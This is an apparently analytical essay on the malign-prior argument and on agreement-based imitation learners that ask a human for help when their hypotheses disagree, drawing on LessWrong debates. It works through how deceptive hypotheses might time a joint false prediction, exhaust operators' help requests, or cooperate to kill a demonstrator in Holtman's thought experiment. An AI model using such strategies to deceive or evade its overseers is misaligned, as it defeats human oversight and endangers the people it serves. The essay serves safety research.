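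Timing may be the easiest of these. michaelcohen himself argued that some moments are so favourable for treachery that a decent fraction of malign models should err at similar times. For example, models with quite different plans could each independently choose a large transfer to an unknown account over routine invoices. Christiano objected that a competent malign model would avoid a moment when many others err if its chance of discovery then was 99.99 percent and some quieter moment offered a small chance of discovery. His objection applies when simultaneous errors lead to a help request. If the whole set gives the same answer, no request follows, so erring at the same time as the others protects each model from discovery.

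Agreement on the output is harder. michaelcohen pointed out that if malign models want different things to happen, each needs its own false prediction. In his view, the argument for malign hypotheses implies that they have similar strategies but diverse goals, and only the similar strategies help them to coincide. How much the diverse goals prevent agreement depends on the number of possible outputs. The clerk can only approve or decline, so when the right answer is to decline, there is one false answer, and any two hypotheses that err on that invoice automatically agree. If the demonstrator writes emails, two malign hypotheses that err at the same step could predict emails with entirely different requests.

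Rough agreement isn't enough under the rule of Cohen and colleagues either. If one hypothesis in the set gives approval a probability of only 0.3, the chance of unaided approval is at most 0.3.

The preference for acting over waiting is also a real restriction, because a malign hypothesis that doesn't join the others can gain weight when they fail. Suppose the agreement set is every hypothesis with more than 1 percent of the weight. Twenty malign hypotheses share 99.9 percent equally, and the true hypothesis has the remaining 0.1 percent, which leaves it outside the set. On a suspicious invoice, nineteen of the malign hypotheses give approval a probability of 0.99, while the twentieth, like the true hypothesis, gives refusal a probability of 0.99. The predictor almost certainly asks the clerk, who declines.

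| | Weight before | Weight after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nineteen | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| The dissenter | 5.0% | 82.5% |
| True hypothesis | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The nineteen have dropped out of the set, and the dissenter has most of the weight. But the failed attempt also raised the true hypothesis above the threshold, so the dissenter isn't free to give whatever false answer it likes. It would be if the prior didn't contain the true hypothesis, because it would then be alone in the set. A joint false answer therefore has to be worth more to every member than the chance of being the last one left. But if the attempt succeeds, the members lose no weight, since the imitator learns only from actions the demonstrator chose.

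A malign hypothesis gains a little by waiting even while an honest hypothesis is in the set because, as michaelcohen noted, it can still shift probability between actions that the demonstrator might take anyway. Suppose the clerk would approve some invoice with probability 0.6, and a malign hypothesis that favors refusal gives approval only 0.3. The lowest probabilities are then 0.3 for approval and 0.4 for refusal, so the predictor asks the clerk with probability 0.3. The clerk refuses 40% of the time when asked, so the total chance of refusal is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52 instead of 0.4. The malign hypothesis has influenced the outcome without a joint false answer, though it loses weight on average whenever the predictor asks.

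### Settling for another model's success

Malign hypotheses might meet these requirements because their goals overlap. In the same thread, a commenter named Ofer replied to the claim that malign models couldn't coordinate by suggesting that they may not need any special skill at game theory if they are partly aligned with each other. Suppose a malign model X could try to seize control itself, with a 0.1 percent chance of success, and that failure would lead the humans to terminate the whole experiment. X might well prefer to let some other malign model, picked at random, seize control instead.

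A little arithmetic shows how much overlap this takes. Let X value its own success at 1, a world that another malign model controls at *v*, and a world that stays under human control at *u*. If its own attempt would succeed with probability *p*, X prefers the other model's success when

*v* > *p* + (1 − *p*) × *u*

With *p* = 0.001 and *u* = 0, any *v* above 0.001 is enough, so X only has to value what the other model would do with the world more than a thousandth as much as its own success.

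michaelcohen agreed that this was possible but expected it to be rare among agents who live in simulated worlds. In his view, our world probably contains very little of value to such agents whether humans optimise it or a random malign model does. He expected some models to reason as Ofer described, but thought that their total weight would be much lower.

The reply is plausible for most pairs of goals. An agent that wants as many copies as possible of one particular crystal would get almost nothing from us and almost nothing from an agent that wants a different crystal. But when *u* is close to zero, X compares the gap between *v* and *u* with *p*, and *p* may also be very small. If the gap is one in a million, X would prefer its own attempt if that had a 0.1 percent chance of success, but not if the chance were one in a billion. Under an agreement rule, the chance for a model that acts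 alone can easily be that low, because any other member that keeps predicting correctly forces a help request. The rule therefore makes supporting someone else's plan more attractive, because it makes solitary plans very unlikely to succeed.

The gap could also be zero or negative. A model might value the two worlds equally, or it might prefer human control because the other malign model would destroy something the first cares about. Such a model has no reason to support the other's plan, even if its own chances are poor. Because agreement must be unanimous, any one such model can block the plan. Ofer's argument therefore requires every model in the agreement set to have overlapping goals.

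This is much more likely if the members have a common origin. If two programs simulate the same civilisation, success for one is success for the other, so *v* is 1. Such families could easily arise. Christiano wrote in the thread that if a malign model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there must be around 2^100 malign models simpler than the intended one, because one could add useless or useful bits to the malign program. michaelcohen accepted this.

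If a rule compares the hundred heaviest hypotheses, adding seven bits to the same malign program would produce enough versions to fill the set. There would be 128 of them, each still 93 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis. All would contain the same agents with the same plan, so their agreement would be no better evidence than a single program's prediction. The designer could merge versions that make identical predictions in every situation, but if the added bits change some harmless detail, the versions would count as different hypotheses and their agreement would still look independent.

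Ofer asked about huge neural networks that were trained to imitate people and turned out to have goals for our world. michaelcohen's answer was about agents in simulated worlds, whose goals have no particular connection to ours or to each other's. It doesn't cover models from the same training process, which could have similar goals for that reason.

### A shared first step

Malign hypotheses with entirely different final goals might still share an intermediate goal. Koen Holtman built a thought experiment on this idea in the thread under michaelcohen's post. The imitator considers a large number of policies, which are its hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions. Holtman gives each policy its own reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. All the policies use the same model to predict the effects of actions. At each step, a policy searches through the possible futures and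 picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will also control every later action.

The demonstrator works alone with the agent and keeps a hammer nearby to smash it if it misbehaves. Every policy's model of the world includes the hammer, so any policy whose goals differ from the demonstrator's does best by taking exactly the action he expects. The policies also predict a moment when the demonstrator will be distracted and the agent can kill him with a single action. Other humans won't be able to prove that the agent was responsible, so it will survive.

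When the moment comes, all the malign policies choose that action, and they start to disagree only at the next step, when each turns to its own goal. They pick the same moment because they share a model of the world, and the same action because a demonstrator with a hammer is an obstacle to almost any goal he doesn't share. They do this without bargaining or reasoning about one another. The example therefore answers the objection that models with different goals must make different false predictions, since they can agree on one false prediction and pursue their different goals afterward.

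#### Holtman's numbers

Holtman then asked whether the true policy would be in the agreement set, where it could object. He assumed 10^10 policies, each with a prior weight of 10^−10. All of them predict the same actions until the fatal step, so their posterior weights remain equal, and the *n*th policy in the ranking has 1/*n* of the total weight of the first *n*. A policy belongs to the set if this share is at least α, so the set contains the first 1/α policies. With α = 10^−4, that is 10,000 of the 10 billion.

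Cohen and colleagues let the imitator break ties arbitrarily. If the tie-break doesn't favour the true policy, the true policy's chance of being among the 10,000 is 10^4 ÷ 10^10, or one in a million. The set then almost certainly contains only malign policies, and the agent kills the demonstrator without asking. The table extends the calculation to other values of α and compares the results with the theorem that the true policy always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/*w*.

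| α | Policies in the set | Chance that the true policy is in the set | Minimum chance under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 10,000 | 1 in a million | None |
| 10^−9 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 | None |
| 10^−11 | All 10 billion | Certain | 90% |
| 10^−13 | All 10 billion | Certain | 99.9% |

The theorem gives lower figures in the last two rows because it also covers demonstrators who act at random, while nothing in Holtman's example is random. With α at or below 10^−10, every policy is in the set and the plan fails. The true policy doesn't predict the fatal action, so the agent asks the demonstrator what to do. His answer refutes all 9,999,999,999 malign policies at once.

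#### What Holtman conceded and what he still disputes

Holtman at first suspected that the true policy would drop out over time, because of the paper's guarantee that help requests become rare. michaelcohen explained that rare requests can still be well timed. If the malign models wait a long time before erring, the imitator doesn't need to ask for help until then, and it asks as soon as they err. After working through the numbers, Holtman agreed that the approach provably solves the problem, at least on some definitions of it, when α is smaller than one divided by the number of policies. He called this progress but noted that the result requires a finite list of policies that includes the true one. He could also imagine cases in which an α that small would still allow reasonably fast learning. He described his example as a limit case that hardly changed his opinion of how safe the approach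 might be in practice.

Holtman's remaining worry is that designers will want a larger α so that the system learns faster. They have reason to, because Cohen and colleagues' bound on help requests grows with the inverse cube of α. In Holtman's example, lowering α from 10^−4 to 10^−11 makes the bound 10^21 times larger. With the larger α, the prior would have to favour the true policy over the malign ones. Holtman doubts that a preference for short programs would do this, since many reward functions are simpler to write down than the one the demonstrator follows.

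michaelcohen answered that there will be plenty of such policies, but that they will leave the posterior when they turn out to be wrong. Holtman replied that this may come too late. After the killing, the malign policies disagree, so the agent asks the demonstrator, who is dead and does nothing. The agent records "do nothing" as the demonstrator's choice, and this eliminates every policy that had anything else in mind. The agent eventually stops acting altogether, having learned to imitate a dead man. Holtman concluded that the mathematics would count this as successful imitation of someone who had always meant to get himself killed. That goes further than the paper does, because its convergence theorem requires α to be smaller than the true policy's prior weight and so promises nothing at α = 10^−4. But the practical complaint stands. The predictor can correct a false answer only if the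 answer leaves someone alive to correct it.

The aftermath also makes the example less convincing as an account of clever conspirators. Each policy expected to control every action after the killing, but at most one of the 10,000 could be right. All of them fail, because the agreement rule still applies and they agree on nothing further. An agent that understood it was one of 10,000 would foresee this and might prefer to wait. A shared first step is attractive to such an agent only if it also settles who benefits afterwards, for instance by handing control to one member or to a compromise they all accept. Holtman's policies kill the demonstrator because they don't look that far ahead, which shows that hypotheses don't have to be good strategists to agree on a disastrous answer.

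### Why unanimity gets harder as the set grows

If the members' goals are unrelated, each additional member makes a joint false answer less likely. Nobody in the debate put numbers on this, so the following illustration is the author's own. Suppose that at some step there are a million possible false outputs, and that each output suits each member with a probability of 1/2, independently of all the others. "Suits" means that the member prefers the result to waiting. The expected number of outputs that suit all *k* members is

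1,000,000 × (1/2)^*k*

The expected number of outputs that all members could accept is 250,000 for two members, about 0.95 for 20, and about 8 × 10^−25, or practically none, for 100.

Each thousandfold increase in opportunities makes room for only about ten more members in the coalition. If the members can wait through a million such steps, they can choose from 10^12 combinations of step and output instead of 10^6, which raises the limit from about 20 members to about 40. The same reasoning gives the designer another reason to choose a small α. Besides keeping the true hypothesis in the set, a small α can admit more hypotheses, and each new one with goals of its own might dissent.

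However, the result is very sensitive to the probability of 1/2. The table gives the expected number of outputs that suit every member if each output is more likely to suit any given member.

| Members | Each output suits a member with probability 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 | 810,000 | 980,100 |
| 20 | About 1 | About 122,000 | About 818,000 |
| 100 | Practically 0 | About 27 | About 366,000 |
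| 10,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Ofer's argument is a reason to move to the right in this table. If a member's only alternative is an almost hopeless attempt of its own, it should accept nearly any result that it likes slightly better than continued human control. With 100 members, the probability has to reach only about 0.87 for one output to suit them all. A compromise would have a similar effect, because an output that gives every member a little of what it wants suits more of them than one that serves a single goal. But even if a compromise exists, all the members would still have to settle on the same one without being able to communicate.

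Shared goals reduce the number of independent tests an output must pass. If the 100 members belong to five families with one goal each, there are only five independent tests, and about 31,000 outputs pass them all. If all 100 are versions of one program, there is only one test.

The 10,000 policies in Holtman's example all choose the same action because each has the same reason to want the demonstrator out of the way, so their preferences are not independent. If they were, each of the million possible outputs would have to suit each policy with a probability of about 99.86 percent before the coalition could expect to find even one that all of them accept. With a shared reason, the coalition needs only one output that is useful for almost any goal, and its members can disagree about the other 999,999.

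## The case that relative weight matters more than coordination

Christiano's main worry about agreement rules is how much weight the malign hypotheses have relative to the true one, rather than whether they can settle on one false answer. In the thread under michaelcohen's post, he asked about this ratio and wrote that a bad one would make the whole approach fail. Malign hypotheses with enough weight would cause trouble even if they never agreed, because each could force a separate help request.

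### Errors at separate moments

Christiano describes a case with *N* hypotheses and *N* decisions. Suppose *N* is a million, the human is deterministic, and 999,999 of the hypotheses are malign. Each malign hypothesis is the only one to disagree at a different decision, and at the one remaining decision they all give the same catastrophic answer. It seems that the predictor therefore has to query the human at every decision.

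michaelcohen pointed out that the hypotheses don't stay symmetrical, because the answers rule some of them out along the way. A lone dissenter uses up one request and removes only itself. The joint error also uses up one request, but it removes every malign hypothesis that is left, and the predictor never has to ask again. If the joint error comes at the first decision, there is one request in all. If it comes at the last, there are 999,999, because by then every malign hypothesis has dissented alone and dropped out. When every position is equally likely, the average is about half a million, so the number still grows in proportion to 1/*w*, as Christiano said.

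The table shows what happens if each of the 999,999 malign hypotheses errs once and the true hypothesis is in the agreement set throughout.

| When the malign hypotheses err | Help requests until only the true one is left |
|---|---|
| All at the same decision | 1 |
| In 1,000 blocs, each at its own decision | 1,000 |
| Each at its own decision | 999,999 |

The malign weight is the same in every row. The rows differ in the number of separate moments at which some hypothesis errs. michaelcohen similarly pointed out that a single model with *n* times the posterior weight of the truth still takes one request to interrupt, not *n*. A joint false answer is therefore the worst plan a coalition could choose against a set that contains an honest hypothesis. When people in the thread first discussed cooperation between malign models, they meant the opposite plan, in which the models err at different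 times to inconvenience the operators as much as possible.

A number of help requests proportional to 1/*w* would be impractical by itself. Christiano guessed that the true model of a human demonstrator has a prior probability *w* below 2^(−10^14), so 1/*w* would have more than 30 trillion digits. michaelcohen relied on ordinary data to eliminate most of the rival models early on. If each observation eliminated half of those remaining, this would take about 10^14 observations. Christiano accepted that this would work for a while, but argued that the phase must end if there are any malign models, because those predict correctly until they choose not to. He also wanted someone to formalise the early phase, since a theorem about help requests is less useful if the practical result depends on a step outside it. michaelcohen agreed, but suspected that the formal version might just restate the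 claim in symbols as an assumption.

Once the careless hypotheses are gone, the number of requests depends on the ratio of malign to true weight. michaelcohen thought that only part of the malign weight should count. Models that err only at an extremely important moment will often err at the same one, so a single request removes them together. Models that err at some random, moderately important moment take more requests to remove. He thought the number of requests was at worst proportional to a smaller ratio, which counts only the weight of these last models, and he didn't consider that fatal.

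### Who would volunteer to fail

Malign hypotheses would strain the operators' patience more by erring at different times, but it is not obvious that they would arrange to do so. michaelcohen called spreading out the errors a public good. It exhausts whatever source of answers the operators rely on, which helps all the remaining malign hypotheses, including those that contributed nothing. A hypothesis that errs early loses its weight and does not benefit, so it has no reason to time its error to inconvenience humans.

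Christiano expected malign models to spread out because he thought competent models would avoid moments when discovery is almost certain. michaelcohen answered that competition can destroy value for everyone, as when firms cut their prices until none makes a profit. Christiano replied that those firms have nowhere else to sell. He compared the models' situation to one with more countries than firms, where a firm that finds one country crowded can move to another.

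He then offered a lower bound on the damage. He assumed that the operators will answer a billion requests, that there are a billion competent malign models, and that whatever the models gain the operators lose. If all the opportunities for a false prediction are ranked by how much harm each would do, the operators should expect to suffer at least as much harm as the billionth most harmful one would do. If they had left a more harmful one unguarded, some model that settled for less made a mistake.

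Requests may be random from the models' point of view, so Christiano adjusted the numbers. If there are two billion models, a budget of a billion requests covers, on average, half of the two billion best opportunities. At least one of these opportunities therefore has at most a one-half chance of a request, and a model that errs there can expect at least half the value of the two-billionth-best opportunity. Christiano added that the argument wasn't fully formal, partly because it needs enough malign models that no single one affects when the operators ask.

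michaelcohen objected that the order of events is wrong. The models choose their moments first, and a request follows because one of them disagrees with the rest. Nobody has to list the billion most dangerous decisions in advance and guard them. A malign model that sees that an honest one will stay in the set can admit defeat, or it can wait and hope that others will exhaust the operators' patience. He compared the others to soldiers who storm the front line and die so that those behind them can win, and asked which models would ever volunteer.

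This answer works as long as the operators keep responding. Christiano's bound applies to an inspector who has to choose where to look, whereas the predictor can look wherever its hypotheses disagree. But if the operators stop after a billion requests, the models that haven't erred yet can act freely, and the dispute is again about models volunteering to go first. michaelcohen cared about the share of steps that lead to a request, not the total number of requests. A billion requests over a million billion steps would be one request per million steps, so the operators would rarely have to respond even if models kept waiting for others to go first.

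The refusal to volunteer also depends on the models having separate goals. Soldiers do storm front lines, because they share a cause with the people behind them. A civilisation that controls a billion output channels could make each of the first 999,999,999 fail at a different moment and keep the last for the real attack, since it would lose nothing it values by sacrificing a channel. michaelcohen's argument is therefore strongest against unrelated agents and weakest against many versions of one program, which may well be the source of a high ratio of malign to true weight.

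### How large the ratio might be

A malign program's weight relative to the intended one doubles with each bit by which it is shorter. Christiano considered models a trillion bits long and said it wouldn't surprise him if the intended model were 100 bits longer than an effective malign one. He would find it surprising if the shortest models of the two kinds were within a ten-millionth of a percent of each other in length, which is 1,000 bits for a trillion-bit model. The exception would be a model that cleanly separates skills from values, so that the intended goal could replace a malign one while adding almost no length.

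A gap of 100 bits also leaves room for about 2^100 padded versions of the malign program. If each version erred at its own moment, operators who answered a billion requests per second would need about 40 trillion years to answer them all. With a gap of 30 bits, they would need about a second, and a human who answered one request per second would need 34 years. Christiano also argued that efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so an agreement rule that runs enough hypotheses to include the true one would multiply the computation needed for every prediction by the same ratio.

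michaelcohen's own best estimate of the gap was negative, meaning that the intended model is the shorter one. A malign model has to compute the truth and then also decide when and how to deviate from it. The part that computes the truth, taken by itself, is an honest model, and it ought to be simpler than the whole.

Christiano answered that a part can take more bits to write down than the whole. A self-extracting archive is shorter than the program it unpacks and runs. Similarly, a malign model could contain agents who work out a compact account of human behaviour and then run it. Someone might try to remove the agents and keep only their method of compressing the human. Christiano said this step is the real difficulty, and that if it always worked, the designer could use the shortest model and wouldn't need an agreement rule. michaelcohen said he did think it always worked, and that he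 worked on malign models in case he was wrong.

He also tried to show that the opposite view leads to a regress. If a malign model tends to outweigh the true one, then on data generated by that malign model, a second malign model should outweigh it, and so on. Christiano didn't think the first step would repeat, because the first malign model gains its advantage by replacing a bad prior with a better one, which lets it identify the truth from less data. A second model would have no such fault to correct, at least on sequences of the same length.

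The ratio therefore depends on how much worse the designers' prior is than the best one available to the attackers. Speed matters too. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist observed that agents inside a computable program can't run the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. For the argument to work, the agents must be able to understand such a predictor well enough to control it, using less computing power than the predictor needs to run. A commenter on the post replied that such gaps are common because different algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ widely in efficiency.

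A similar exchange took place in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One commenter proposed a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and pointed out that its total error has a fixed bound relative to any program on the list. Another objected that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes too much computation. The search might then find a more efficient predictor with a better prior. If that predictor had goals, it could delay its first false prediction indefinitely.

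### What the attackers might know that the prior leaves out

A program that simulates physics also needs a rule that specifies which part of the simulated world the data come from. Kosoy and Christiano call this a bridge rule. For a predictor on Earth, the rule must identify one stream of data among all the places and times in the universe, and that may take a great many bits.

Importance weighting could let the attackers locate our data with fewer bits. They care only about places where someone uses a predictor to help make an important decision, so they choose only among those. As an invented example, suppose it takes 300 bits to locate our data among all possible streams but 160 bits to locate them among the important ones. If specifying the attackers' universe and output channel takes another 100 bits, the malign explanation needs 260 bits and the straightforward one needs 300. The malign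 explanation then has 2^40 (about a trillion) times as much weight.

Christiano also mentioned an anthropic update, which adjusts for the fact that someone is making the observations. The universal prior includes no such adjustment. Wyeth notes that, under this prior, the data might come from the inside of a star or from a random cloud of dust. Attackers who assume that an observer exists put no weight on those cases. According to Christiano, they may also have learned, as they evolved, logical facts that the written prior leaves out, or they may know a better programming language to base the prior on.

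Kosoy at first thought that assuming a very high ratio was self-defeating. If the malign hypothesis explains our data much better than the true one, we should conclude that we live in a malign simulation. AI risk would then be a comparatively minor problem, since the simulators would probably switch us off after the attack. Kosoy reasoned that the hypothesis could gain such a large advantage only by making the laws of physics shorter to state, for instance by predicting the values of physical constants. If we weren't in a simulation, the constants would match those predictions only by an extraordinary coincidence.

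Christiano replied that the shortest program that predicts well on a given computer will probably include reasoning about which parts of reality matter, and that this implies nothing about how reality works. Kosoy later withdrew the objection. The malign hypothesis can compress the bridge rule by explaining why the AI is at a point so suitable for an attack, so it doesn't have to compress physics.

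Wyeth argues that we needn't share the predictor's conclusion. The universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so the true hypothesis needs extra bits to specify the predictor's position. The attackers save 140 of these bits in the example above. A person would never penalize the truth this way, because people know that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it.

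### Mending the prior or keeping up with the attackers

Kosoy then proposed a prior that wouldn't give attackers this advantage. It produces a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior, to represent the physics.
2. Draw a number *n* from a distribution that often gives large values.
3. Build a random finite automaton with *n* states, which is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between its states according to a fixed table.
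4. Feed the program's output through the automaton, and treat the result as the data.

The automaton is the bridge rule. It has to be easy to compute but can be long to describe, because the prior already supplies large random automata, so the length reduces a hypothesis's weight very little. An explanation that shortens the bridge rule therefore no longer gains much weight. Kosoy remarked that the new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor, which theorists usually ignore, but that the original problem is "merely" a constant factor too.

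Christiano had considered something similar but ran into trouble with giant universes that perform every possible computation. Such a universe has a very short description, and a hypothesis might then use the simple bridge rule to pick out any computation. Kosoy replied that to pick out a program of *n* bits, the automaton must contain a particular smaller machine with about *n* states. A random automaton with *m* states has about *m*^*n* ways to place those states, but because each state has two transitions, each placement is right with a probability of only *m*^(−2*n*). The chance that the automaton contains the machine is therefore about *m*^(−*n*). For *n* = 100 and *m* = 1,000, that is about 10^(−300), compared with about 10^(−30) for writing the program down in the ordinary way.

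The calculation closes that loophole, but Kosoy had only outlined a theorem that two agents with this prior and roughly the same information should reach similar conclusions. Christiano found the approach frightening, because an attacker can exploit any fault the designers overlook. Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that if the prior is biased towards some type of universe, attackers who evolved there will tend to share the bias and aim at universes of the same type, which makes them worse at imitating ours. Most biases would therefore lower the weight of malign hypotheses as well as the weight of the true one.

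Christiano preferred to keep up with the attackers' reasoning instead of anticipating all of it. If agents inside one of the hypotheses notice that certain decisions deserve more attention, he thought, the predictor should detect this too and weight its own beliefs accordingly. He thought a system unable to do this would be in trouble for other reasons. Kosoy found the proposal unclear but argued similarly that the malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm that is somehow aware of both explanations. Christiano doubted anyone knew how to write such an algorithm for the predictor, which has to search for all its hypotheses, while the attackers need to think about only a few.

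### The premises and their recent critics

By 2025 the disagreement had narrowed to a few premises. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, *AI Magazine*, November 2025) examines a version of the argument for predictors that imitate people. Cohen and Hutter call it the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be arranging everything he observed. It shares most of its premises with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, except that the beings choose at random what to broadcast to any predictor that may be simulating them, and sometimes match its observations exactly. The argument also requires this explanation of the observations to be simple enough for the predictor to give it substantial weight.

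Cohen and Hutter accept that such an explanation is coherent but dispute its weight. Wherever the beings' broadcasts come from, the beings choose from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. A predictor could use that distribution directly and leave out the beings. The invented figures from before show why this matters, with *D* as the number of bits needed to define "important and exploitable".

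| Explanation of the data | Extra description | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 300 to locate the data among all streams | 300 |
| Direct importance weighting | *D* to define importance, 160 to locate the data | 160 + *D* |
| Intelligent beings | 100 for their universe and output channel, 160 to locate the data | 260 |

All three also have to specify our physics, so those bits cancel. The straightforward explanation is 40 bits longer than the one involving the beings, but direct importance weighting is shorter than theirs whenever *D* is less than 100. Cohen and Hutter think it clearly is shorter. They argue that the broadcasting scheme doesn't follow from intelligence alone, because the beings would also have to not mind the resources it uses or never being able to check whether it worked. They also say Christiano's 2016 post wrongly suggests that the bits needed to locate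 the data leave room for the beings to do better, since the beings have to locate the data too. They believe he once accepted this point, but say later conversations didn't make his position clear.

They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler than direct importance weighting, we should believe it about our own lives. This resembles the objection that Kosoy withdrew and has the same weakness. A person who already takes for granted that she is an observer with decisions to make doesn't need *D* bits or 100 bits to specify that fact.

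Wyeth is less confident about the same comparison. He agrees that if someone could write the definition of intelligence directly into a program, this would be simpler than simulating a universe to produce it. He isn't sure whether the definition is longer than the attackers' physics, but says it can't be much longer, because that physics already gives rise to intelligence. If this also holds for the definition of importance, there is always an honest explanation nearly as short as the malign one. If *D* is 110 in the example, the malign explanation has about a thousand times the weight of the honest one, which is enough to control an average but far too little to push the honest one out of an agreement set with a threshold of one in a billion. However, the definition of "exploitable" might be much longer than that of intelligence, and the attackers can work it out without making their program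 any longer.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* also quotes a different estimate by Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates. He supposes that the attackers' universe has our physics but different starting conditions, and that they can run a trillion simulations of our planet. The program for each planet, real or simulated, consists of the shared physics, the starting conditions of the universe containing it, and a pointer to it. If these programs are about equally long, each simulation weighs about as much as the real planet, and together the simulations outweigh it by about a trillion to one. The attackers can also restart a simulation from the latest real observations after each intervention, so their combined weight doesn't fall when a predicted intervention fails to happen.

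Dai's estimate assumes that advanced civilisations commonly run such simulations. Wyeth adds that each program must specify the moment of the intervention. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time. The predictor should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation, but that could take many years, and concern about an intervention would be strongest around important decisions.

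Wyeth's other requirements for the attackers also affect their weight. Their universe must be simple and contain a lot of usable computing power. Intelligent life must evolve fairly early in it because, as Demski noticed, pointing to a very late moment takes many bits. Even if all the requirements hold, Wyeth doesn't expect the attackers to beat the alternatives by a wide margin. His post was the newest listed in a June 2026 copy of *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

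### What an agreement rule demands of the attackers

The malign-prior argument was originally about predictors that average their hypotheses' predictions. Malign hypotheses can sway such a predictor by weight alone, without coordinating. Suppose that only the true hypothesis and malign ones are left, and that the true hypothesis gives approval of the suspicious transfer a probability of 0.01 while the malign ones give it 0.99. If the malign hypotheses have a tenth of the total weight, the predictor approves with a probability of about 11 percent. This rises to 50 percent if they have half the weight, and to about 99 percent if they outweigh the true hypothesis by a thousand to one.

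Coordination helps the attackers here, but only in proportion to the weight of the hypotheses that coordinate. If malign hypotheses hold 99.9 percent of the weight and only a fifth of them choose this invoice, while the rest predict honestly, the chance of approval is still about 21 percent. A single malign hypothesis with that much weight could produce the same chance of approval.

Developers often train a model to earn rewards while penalising it for departing from a trusted predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that when this predictor is a Bayesian average, staying close to it doesn't guarantee staying close to the person the predictor imitates, even if none of its hypotheses are malign. The usual penalty is logarithmic, so the model could follow a hypothesis with 1 percent of the weight indefinitely for a total expected penalty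 of at most about 6.6 bits.

Under an agreement rule, the argument also requires that every member of the agreement set give the same false answer and that no benign member be there to give the right one. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, a false answer is equally unlikely to be approved unaided whether malign hypotheses outweigh the true one by ten to one or a trillion to one.

Relative weight still matters because it determines how large the bound on help requests must be to keep the true hypothesis in the set. If the malign hypotheses outweigh the true one by a factor of 2^100, the threshold α has to be below about 2^(−100). The bound grows with the inverse cube of α, so it rises by a factor of 2^300 compared with a threshold near 1. Operators who can't accept a bound that large will choose a higher threshold and lose the true hypothesis. Even then, if the malign weight is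 spread over unrelated civilisations rather than versions of one program, those civilisations have to find an answer that suits all of them without being able to communicate.

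## Whether hypotheses that cannot communicate could settle on a joint plan

Suppose the true hypothesis has dropped out of the agreement set, and the remaining hypotheses describe agents from unrelated civilisations, each with its own goals. No honest hypothesis can block them any more, but they still have to give the same false answer at the same step without communicating beforehand. Hubinger expected deceptive models to manage this, and in the thread under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* he asked why they shouldn't be able to solve such coordination problems.

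### Cooperators and defectors that anyone could write down

michaelcohen answered that the models act only once and don't interact causally. (This rules out the usual way of enforcing a deal, which is to retaliate in a later round.) When two models cooperate, he argued, a third that defects gains just as much from their cooperation as they do. Such defectors certainly exist, because anyone can write one down. A cooperative model would therefore have to cooperate with everybody, defectors included, and he thought that was a bad move under any decision theory. The theories he had seen that recommend cooperating without contact make it depend on whether the other side cooperates too.

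Hubinger replied that one can write down cooperators just as easily, whether or not they follow a decision theory we would call reasonable, and he expected them to win out. michaelcohen objected that cooperators would need longer descriptions, and 20 extra bits would cut a cooperator's prior weight about a millionfold. He also argued that cooperators could outcompete defectors only by getting a larger share of the gains from cooperation. He compared them to people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen and lose it to anyone willing to eat it almost ripe.

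The length argument is stronger under an agreement rule than he made it. The agreement set consists of the heaviest hypotheses, so if cooperators are 20 bits longer than comparable defectors, any set that contains the cooperators also contains those defectors, which are heavier. Waiting doesn't help the cooperators, because hypotheses that make the same predictions keep the same relative weights.

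If hypotheses cooperate by default and defection takes 20 extra bits, a defector has about a millionth of a cooperator's weight. A defector with so little weight can still spoil the plan, but only if it belongs to the set, which requires the threshold α to be below roughly one in a million. michaelcohen said he was claiming only that defectors exist, not that they have much weight.

The fruit-tree comparison fits a joint false answer less well. When michaelcohen made it, cooperation still meant spreading errors over time, which helps even models that contribute nothing. A joint false answer succeeds only if every model gives it at once. A model that defects by predicting correctly makes the others fail, so it can't share in their success and can gain only by outlasting them.

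### What a holdout stands to gain

This game is the author's own illustration. The agreement set has three malign members with equal weight and different goals, and no benign member. Control over the prediction at a decisive moment is worth 1. If all three give the same false answer, they share control and each gets 1/3. If two give the false answer and the third predicts correctly, the predictor queries the demonstrator, whose answer eliminates the two. The third is then alone in the set and can later gain the full 1.

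| What the other two do | Payoff from erring | Payoff from predicting correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both err | 1/3 | 1 |
| One errs | 0 | Whatever one of two survivors can expect |
| Neither errs | 0 | Whatever one of three survivors can expect |

Survivors can't expect less than 0, so predicting correctly is at least as good in every row and much better in the first. A member that chooses independently, treating the other two choices as fixed, will therefore predict correctly. If all three choose this way, none of them ever errs, and the predictor keeps giving correct answers even though no hypothesis in its agreement set is honest.

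The temptation depends on how likely the holdout is to succeed later. It may not succeed, because the operators may shut the project down after the failed attempt, or the demonstrator's answer may give the true hypothesis enough weight to return to the set. If the holdout succeeds later with probability *q*, betraying the other two is worth *q* and joining them is worth 1/3, so it gains from betrayal only if *q* is above 1/3. Larger coalitions are harder to hold together because each member's equal share is smaller. With 20 members the share is 1/20, so a 6 percent chance of later success is enough to tempt each of them.

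If the operators would end the project after one suspicious disagreement, they unintentionally make coordination easier, because *q* is then close to zero and the members gain nothing by betraying each other. Each member still needs to be confident that the others will err, since a member that errs without them is eliminated.

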